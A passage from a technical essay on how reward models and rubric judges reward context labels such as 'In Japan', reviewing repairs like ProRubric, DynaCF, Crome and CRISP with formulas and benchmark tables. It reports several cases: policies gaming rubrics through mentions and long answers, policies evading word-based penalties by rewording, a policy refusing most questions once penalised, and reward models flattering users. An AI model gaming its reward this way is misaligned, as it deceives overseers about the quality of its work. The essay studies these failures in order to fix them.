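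An overseer could run this comparison at each checkpoint without deciding in advance which phrases count as labels. If country names moved up the list, the overseer would have a reason to start counting them. But the names would also move up if the policy had learned more about those countries, so the overseer would still need to check whether the policy's answers were right.

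## Can the evaluator be repaired?

Several repairs make evaluators respond more to substance, but nobody has shown that any of them removes the bonus for context labels. The bonus may not have to be removed completely. A wrong answer with a label outscores a right answer without one only when the label effect is larger than the substance effect, so a developer can shrink the first or enlarge the second. In the tipping example, the label effect was 0.9 and the substance effect was 0.6. If the evaluator learned enough about Japan to raise the substance effect to 1.5, it would score both right answers above both wrong ones, even if it still added 0.9 for "In Japan".

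That would be good enough for choosing among finished answers, but not for training on questions the policy always gets wrong. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, the label can still separate them even though the substance effect can't.

### Writing criteria before the verdict

Zhang and colleagues propose Think-as-Locals, a method that trains a generative reward model to write down what a good answer should contain for the relevant culture before choosing between answers. For the tipping question, a useful criterion would be "says that restaurants do not expect tips".

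GRPO trains the model with two rewards. One is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The other measures how much the written criteria help the model reach the correct verdict:

criteria reward = average, over the tokens of the correct verdict, of [P(token) with the criteria − P(token) without them]

If the model would choose the right answer with a probability of 0.55 without criteria and 0.85 after writing them, the criteria receive a reward of 0.30. When the model reaches the wrong verdict, the researchers substitute the correct one and calculate the probability the model gave it, so good criteria can still receive a reward.

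The table shows accuracy on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of CARB, the paper's benchmark of cultural questions, and of M-RewardBench, a general benchmark. RM-R1 is a rival method that also reasons before judging.

| Reward model (7 billion parameters) | CARB | M-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained as a judge | 62.6 | 77.1 |
| RM-R1, as released | 54.6 | 77.8 |
| RM-R1, retrained on Zhang and colleagues' data | 75.5 | 79.2 |
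| Think-as-Locals | 78.8 | 80.4 |

Most of the 16.2-point gain on CARB doesn't depend on the method's own rewards. Retraining RM-R1 on the same data raised its score by 20.9 points, to within 3.3 points of Think-as-Locals. The same retraining added only 1.4 points on M-RewardBench, so the data helped mainly with questions like CARB's. The data combined two existing collections, HelpSteer3 and CARE, with examples the researchers curated. If they made those examples the way they made CARB, where wrong answers come from models given notes on another culture, some of the gain may come from learning to recognise that kind of wrong answer.

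The comparison also lacks a model trained on the same data without any reasoning, so it can't show how much the reasoning contributes. When the researchers removed one reward at a time, accuracy fell most without the correctness reward, which suggests that this reward contributes the most. Without the criteria reward, the model's output became more random and its length more erratic.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their label test on the trained model. They report that changing the cultural concept affected its scores more than before training and that surface changes affected them less, especially once the model had written its criteria. That is encouraging, but their discussion again groups label, language and rephrasing changes together. Before training, the 7B model had reacted far more to a change of language than to a missing label, so most of the improvement could be a weaker reaction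 to language changes. They also didn't add labels to wrong answers.

The criteria reward has its own weakness, because it rewards any criterion that makes the correct verdict more likely. In CARB's question about Japanese attitudes to technology, only the right answer mentions Japan. In training examples like this, the criterion "refers explicitly to Japan" would receive as much reward as a criterion about what Japanese people believe. Developers could prevent this by including pairs in which only the wrong answer names the culture.

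### Making criteria count together

ProRubric, the method in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, changes how a rubric combines its criteria so that easy points do less to offset a missed decision. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's weight only if it satisfies every criterion in that group.

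Write q for each criterion, with 1 if the answer meets a desirable criterion or avoids an undesirable one, and 0 otherwise. Write W for a group's weight, which is the sum of its criteria's weights with minus signs ignored. Then:

group score S = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

reward = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + WₖSₖ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₖ)

Each group also has a failure clause, a sentence describing something that makes the group's score zero whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. In practice, a language model rewrites each group as a short description ending in the failure clause, and the judge gives the group a single yes or no instead of multiplying anything.

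Grouping criteria can reverse the ranking of the two answers in the car accident example. Four of the rubric's criteria were listing warning signs (10 points), not committing to one diagnosis (9), stating that the pain followed an accident (8) and describing whiplash (7). When the points were added up, the answer with no warning signs earned 24 and the safer answer earned 19. Suppose one group contains the warning signs and the caution about diagnosis, and another contains the accident and whiplash. The answer without warning signs then loses its 9 points for caution and drops to 15, while the safer answer keeps its 19.

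Grouping an important criterion with one that only rewards a mention would do harm, because it would make the mention compulsory. For example, if the warning signs were grouped with the accident, and the caution about diagnosis with whiplash, the safer answer would score zero because it mentions neither the accident nor whiplash, while the other answer would score 16.

Grouping also changes how many points a mention adds. Under the sum, an 8-point mention always adds 8. In a group worth 30 points, it adds 30 times the probability that the answer meets the group's other criteria, assuming the criteria are independent. That is 3 points if the probability is 10 percent and 27 if it is 90 percent. The mention adds little to an answer that is otherwise failing, as it should for labels, but a lot to one that is otherwise complete.

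### How much of the damage does grouping undo?

The researchers repeated the edits to 300 clinical answers from before training, this time scoring them in three ways. One of these, "grouped only", keeps the original wording of the criteria and adds no failure clauses.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped only | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
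| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A harmless paraphrase added about 1 point under all three, so ProRubric gives little extra reward for naming the context. Unlike the sum, it also penalises the needless test. But deleting the key advice still lowers the score by only 2.2 points, less than one would hope if the advice was essential.

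The untrained model scored 54.1 on appropriateness, its score on the physicians' held-out criteria. After training, it scored 26.0 with the sum and 36.8 with ProRubric, so ProRubric recovered about 38 percent of the loss. Coverage, the score on each conversation's own rubric, rose from 32.1 to 35.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the ProRubric policy met both of the physicians' criteria but used 5,300 characters.

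One reason for the remaining loss is that group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing others. Unrequested material also still raises the score. Under ProRubric, naming an item raised the score 6 percent as much as adding relevant substance did, compared with 32 percent under the sum. If that 6 percent corresponds to the 2.2 points in the table, adding substance raised the score by roughly 37 points, more than the 22.7 under the sum. The trained policy's answers averaged 9,800 characters, about three times the length of the untrained model's. Without a rubric, the two judges disagreed about whether the trained policy's answers were better than the untrained model's.

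The ablations raise doubts about which part of ProRubric matters.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Grouped only | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
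| Judge reads the original checklist and gives one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score did as well as ProRubric and needs no grouping. Strict all-or-nothing credit did no better than partial credit. None of the successful versions scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. In science, however, the methods that kept the criteria separate or unaltered recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

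Stopping early might help more than any of these changes. In a rerun, the ProRubric policy's appropriateness score fell from 55.8 before training to 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 by the end. Another option is to drop the rubric reward and train the model to imitate the example answers. This raised appropriateness and gave about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric, but accuracy on a medical exam fell by 5.7 points.

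A more direct fix for context labels would make the credit for a label depend on whether the substance is right. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a similar system, GEAR, which graphs how criteria depend on each other and gives less credit for a criterion when its prerequisites probably don't hold. In a tipping rubric, "names the country" could have "states the right custom" as its prerequisite. Someone has to identify these dependencies, and the judge still has to know the custom. The same goes for a failure clause such as "gives a rule that is wrong for Japan".

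### Training a reward model to ignore surface features

A reward model has no checklist to rearrange, so developers have to change its training or its internal representations. DynaCF, which Liu and colleagues developed, changes how much each training pair counts. Fixed rules remove surface features such as formatting or stock phrases from the preferred answer. The method then checks how far this moves the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one:

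sensitivity = average change in the lead + penalty × share of edits that reverse the ranking

weight of the pair = the larger of 0.1 and (1 − sensitivity)

Suppose the reward model scores a preferred answer that says "In Japan" 1.5 points above the rejected answer, but only 0.6 points above it when the label is removed. The lead changes by 0.9 points without reversing, so the pair counts for a tenth of its normal weight. The reward model keeps learning from other pairs, in which the lead doesn't depend on the label.

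On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the showier style, DynaCF raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reward model from 41.3 to 50.0 percent and that of an 8-billion-parameter model from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. Accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed. Guessing would get 50 percent, so the smaller model, which had favored the showier wrong answers, still did no better than chance.

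When the researchers calculated the sensitivities only once, before training, accuracy on the hard comparisons fell to 38.5 percent, worse than with ordinary training. An untrained reward model hasn't yet developed the tendencies the test is meant to detect. A developer who measured label effects with an early version of the model and then fixed the weights could make the same mistake.

Fein and colleagues instead edit a finished reward model, using a method they call mechanistic reward shaping. They collect its internal state, a long list of numbers, for answers with and without some feature. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then subtract the part of each answer's state h that lies along p:

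new h = h − α × (p · h) × p

If h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), removing all of h's component along p (α = 1) leaves (0, 4), and removing half of it (α = 0.5) leaves (1.5, 4). The reward model calculates its score from the resulting vector.

Removing a length direction reduced the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same question from 0.10 to 0.04. The share of maths questions for which the chosen answer was correct rose slightly, from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The method needs few labelled examples and no retraining.

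Crome, from Srivastava and colleagues, adds new pairs of answers to the reward model's training data. A language model lists the attributes that should determine how good an answer to each question is, such as accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Other pairs teach the reward model what to ignore by putting two answers under an unrelated question and labeling them a tie. In the paper's example, two answers about a Renaissance comedy appear under a question about standards for serial cables.

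Crome raised accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2 to 87.8 percent. It also reduced length bias, raising accuracy from 65.3 to 83.1 percent on 1,105 pairs where the correct answer was at least 20 tokens shorter. On reWordBench, it beat RRM, an earlier robust training method, on 21 of 23 kinds of harmless change, but scored 31 points lower on one that appends code to the text.

The tie pairs would probably not teach a reward model to ignore context labels. When the question is about cables, the whole answer is irrelevant, including "In Japan". The model could learn to score irrelevant answers equally and still reward the label when the question is about Japan. The list of attributes is also a risk. If the language model lists "cultural specificity" as a mark of quality, its improved answers may just name the country more often, and training on them would then teach the reward model to favor the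 label.

### Can a label lose its bonus and still be useful?

Nobody seems to have tried these three methods on context labels. The main difficulty is that labels are sometimes informative. "In Japan" adds information to an answer when the question is only "Should I tip?", but not when the question already names Japan. A repair that subtracts the same amount from the score of every labelled answer will be wrong in at least one of these cases.

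Fein and colleagues found this problem with flattery. They tested whether reward models side with a user who suggests an answer, using only questions the models could answer correctly by themselves. The models agreed with wrong suggestions 24 to 63 percent of the time. The researchers couldn't lower that rate by removing a direction for agreement without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other trade-offs.

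Their experiment with confidence labels is even closer to this problem. They added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether a reward model preferred high confidence on the questions it got right. The table shows this correlation before and after they removed the directions for confidence. A higher correlation is better.

| Reward model | Before | Half removed | Fully removed |
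|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Full removal helped the model that had mostly rewarded high confidence regardless of correctness. It hurt the two Llama models, whose preferences already carried more information about correctness. Half removal helped two models and left the third about the same. The same may well be true of context labels, so a developer would have to tune the strength of the removal for each reward model.

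A direction calculated from answers about Japan could also capture the idea of Japan as well as the habit of naming it, and the reward model can't score the advice correctly without that idea. Averaging over many countries should help, because the labelled answers would then have in common that they name a country, not which country they name. If the repair worked, the two-by-two test should show a smaller label effect and an unchanged substance effect for questions that name the country, while some of the label effect should remain for vague questions.

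The most promising data for retraining a reward model is pairs of answers written for this purpose. If the question names Japan, a right answer that doesn't mention Japan should score higher than a wrong answer that does, and two right answers that differ only in whether they mention Japan should score the same. If the question is just "Should I tip?", the right answer that mentions Japan should score higher than the one that doesn't. A reward model can meet all three conditions only by taking the question into account. Writing these pairs requires someone who knows the right answer for each country.

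### A reward model for cultural norms

One way to supply that knowledge is to build it into the training data. *CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,636 cultural norms into 4,192 scenarios from 19 cultures. Each scenario leaves its norm unstated and has a character decide what to do, for example whether to open a farewell gift from German colleagues in front of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored answers to these scenarios from 1 to 5, with the norm as a reference. The researchers instructed it to score only what would happen if someone followed the advice, and to give no credit for cultural vocabulary or for naming the norm. An answer that only suggested checking local customs didn't count as a solution. These instructions address label bonuses almost directly. The researchers then turned the scores into pairs and trained two small reward models on them.

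The larger CRISP model, which has 4 billion parameters, then selected the best of 16 answers. Its selections averaged 3.92, compared with 3.60 for answers chosen at random and 3.83 for the best general reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. On CultureForest, a separate benchmark with its own scoring method, the CRISP model raised the score from 56.9 to 60.2, while all seven general reward models did worse than random choice.

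CultureForest is stronger evidence than the researchers' own test, because GPT-5.6 Sol both labelled the training data and graded that test. However, two human annotators checked 100 answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

The researchers also compared three answers to each of 71 scenarios, all similar in length and style. One recommends the right action, another is polite but avoids committing to it, and the third recommends the opposite. General reward models often scored the right answer above the vague one, but were considerably less reliable at scoring it above the opposite one. In the German example, they favored the advice to thank everyone warmly and open the gift later in private, although the norm was to open it at once. The CRISP model scored right answers above opposite ones more reliably. So training on the consequences of advice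 can enlarge the substance effect, but this comparison can't show whether it also reduces the effects of style or of naming the culture, because the researchers varied neither.

### Does CRISP's extra reward pay for naming the norm?

When they used the reward model to train policies, Yuan and colleagues added a second reward for grounding an answer in the relevant norm. The policy writes an answer and a separate rationale. The main reward model reads only the answer. A classifier reads both, together with the correct norm, and estimates the probability that the response is "grounded":

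total reward = cultural reward + λ × P(grounded)

The cultural reward lies between 0 and 1, and λ values of 0.1 and 0.2 worked well in most settings.

This reward could favor responses that merely name the norm, because the researchers trained the classifier to distinguish responses that successfully used the norm from responses that failed to identify it, and left out other kinds of failure. The classifier therefore probably saw few or no examples in which the rationale states the norm correctly but the answer recommends the wrong action, and it might classify such a response as grounded. With λ = 0.2, stating the norm could then add as much as 0.2 to the total reward, and GRPO would magnify even that difference if the group's answers were otherwise about equally good.

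The results suggest that this didn't become dominant. The table shows scores for policies trained from Qwen3-4B. NormCompass is the researchers' own test, in which the grader ignores the rationale, and CulShield uses yes-or-no questions to test cultural knowledge.

| Training reward | NormCompass (1–5) | CultureForest | CulShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.27 | 56.2 | 73.1 |
| General reward model (Skywork) | 3.52 | 24.0 | 76.7 |
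| CRISP | 3.69 | 57.6 | 80.2 |
| CRISP with the grounding reward | 3.86 | 60.3 | 77.9 |

All three trained models gave better answers on NormCompass, which suggests that they learned more than to recite norms in their rationales. However, two of them gained only 0.06 and 0.07 points, and cultural knowledge scores on CulShield fell for two of the three when the grounding reward was added.

A direct check would be easy because the researchers already have answers that recommend the opposite of the norm. They could write a rationale for each answer that states the norm correctly, then see whether the classifier's estimate rises. If it does, adding these responses to the classifier's training data, labeled "ungrounded", should help.

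In the Skywork row, training against a general reward model raised the score on one cultural test and cut it by more than half on another. Invalid formatting explains almost none of the fall. Yuan and colleagues don't count how often the trained model's answers named the culture, so it isn't clear what the model had learned.

### Does it help to give the judge the facts?

An easier repair is to put the correct background in the judge's prompt. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested this with 13 judges that decide whether a user's request is safe. One set of 194 English requests used slang or referred to events that the judges had probably not seen in training. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms) by 0.06. Irrelevant explanations did no noticeable harm.

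For regional knowledge, however, correct explanations gave no consistent benefit. The test used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which needed niche local knowledge. The researchers think most of the judges already understood the terms. In both sets of requests, judges changed their verdicts more often when the words were rarer, which fits the idea that new information mainly affects verdicts that were not firm to begin with.

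Judges tended not to follow instructions that contradicted their training. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges should have changed more than 15 percent of their verdicts on the multilingual requests, but they changed about 5 percent. Leaving out the definition made almost no difference to accuracy. Yet most judges were able to follow unfamiliar definitions, since they could apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe.

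For tipping in Japan, this suggests that a judge would use the rule in its prompt if its training favored no answer, but might ignore the rule if its training strongly favored the opposite. What a model has learned about restaurant customs is probably easier to override than its safety training, which is unusually intensive. A developer can test this guess by measuring the substance effect with and without the rule.

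Changing the judge's task may work better than adding facts. When Alloula and colleagues asked judges to answer "class 1" or "class 2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", with the same definitions, the judges adapted more than twice as well to the changed rules. A developer could ask the judge only whether an answer tells the visitor to tip, and have a program compare the judge's reply with the known custom. Since the judge wouldn't rate the answer's quality, the phrase "In Japan" would be unlikely to raise the score. This works for facts that someone can look up, but not for tone or tact.

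### Why not just penalise labels?

The simplest repair would be to subtract points whenever an answer names the country. In the tipping example, a penalty of 0.9 would cancel the label effect exactly. But a real evaluator's bonus for naming the country probably varies by country. Suppose it gives nothing for naming Germany and 0.6 for being right. With the same penalty, a correct answer that names Germany would score below a wrong one that doesn't. Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with length. Reward models whose developers had tried to remove a preference for long answers could score short wrong answers above long correct ones.

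A policy can also avoid the penalty without improving, for example by replacing "In Japan" with a mention of Tokyo or yen. *hacktrace* (2026) reports this kind of evasion in programming tasks, where a penalty based on the words in a model's output failed because the model changed its wording. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system that could respond to such changes. During training, a language model looks for new tricks and proposes a penalty for each, and the system keeps only penalties supported by evidence from at least two groups of answers. The system could detect a switch from "Japan" to "Tokyo", but it would still have to identify when naming the place was useful.

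Penalties can also lead a policy to worse behavior. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, models raised their reward by copying sentences from retrieved documents. A penalty for copying made the model decline most questions. A KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, held copying at its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. A policy that loses points for naming Japan might likewise answer "Tipping customs vary, so check locally", which is never wrong but doesn't help the visitor.

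Even a penalty that worked as intended could leave the visitor worse off. "Restaurants expect a tip of about 15 percent" is as wrong as before, and without the label the visitor can no longer tell which country the advice was meant for. A developer could avoid this by penalising the label only in wrong answers, but an evaluator that could identify those answers could deduct points for the error itself.
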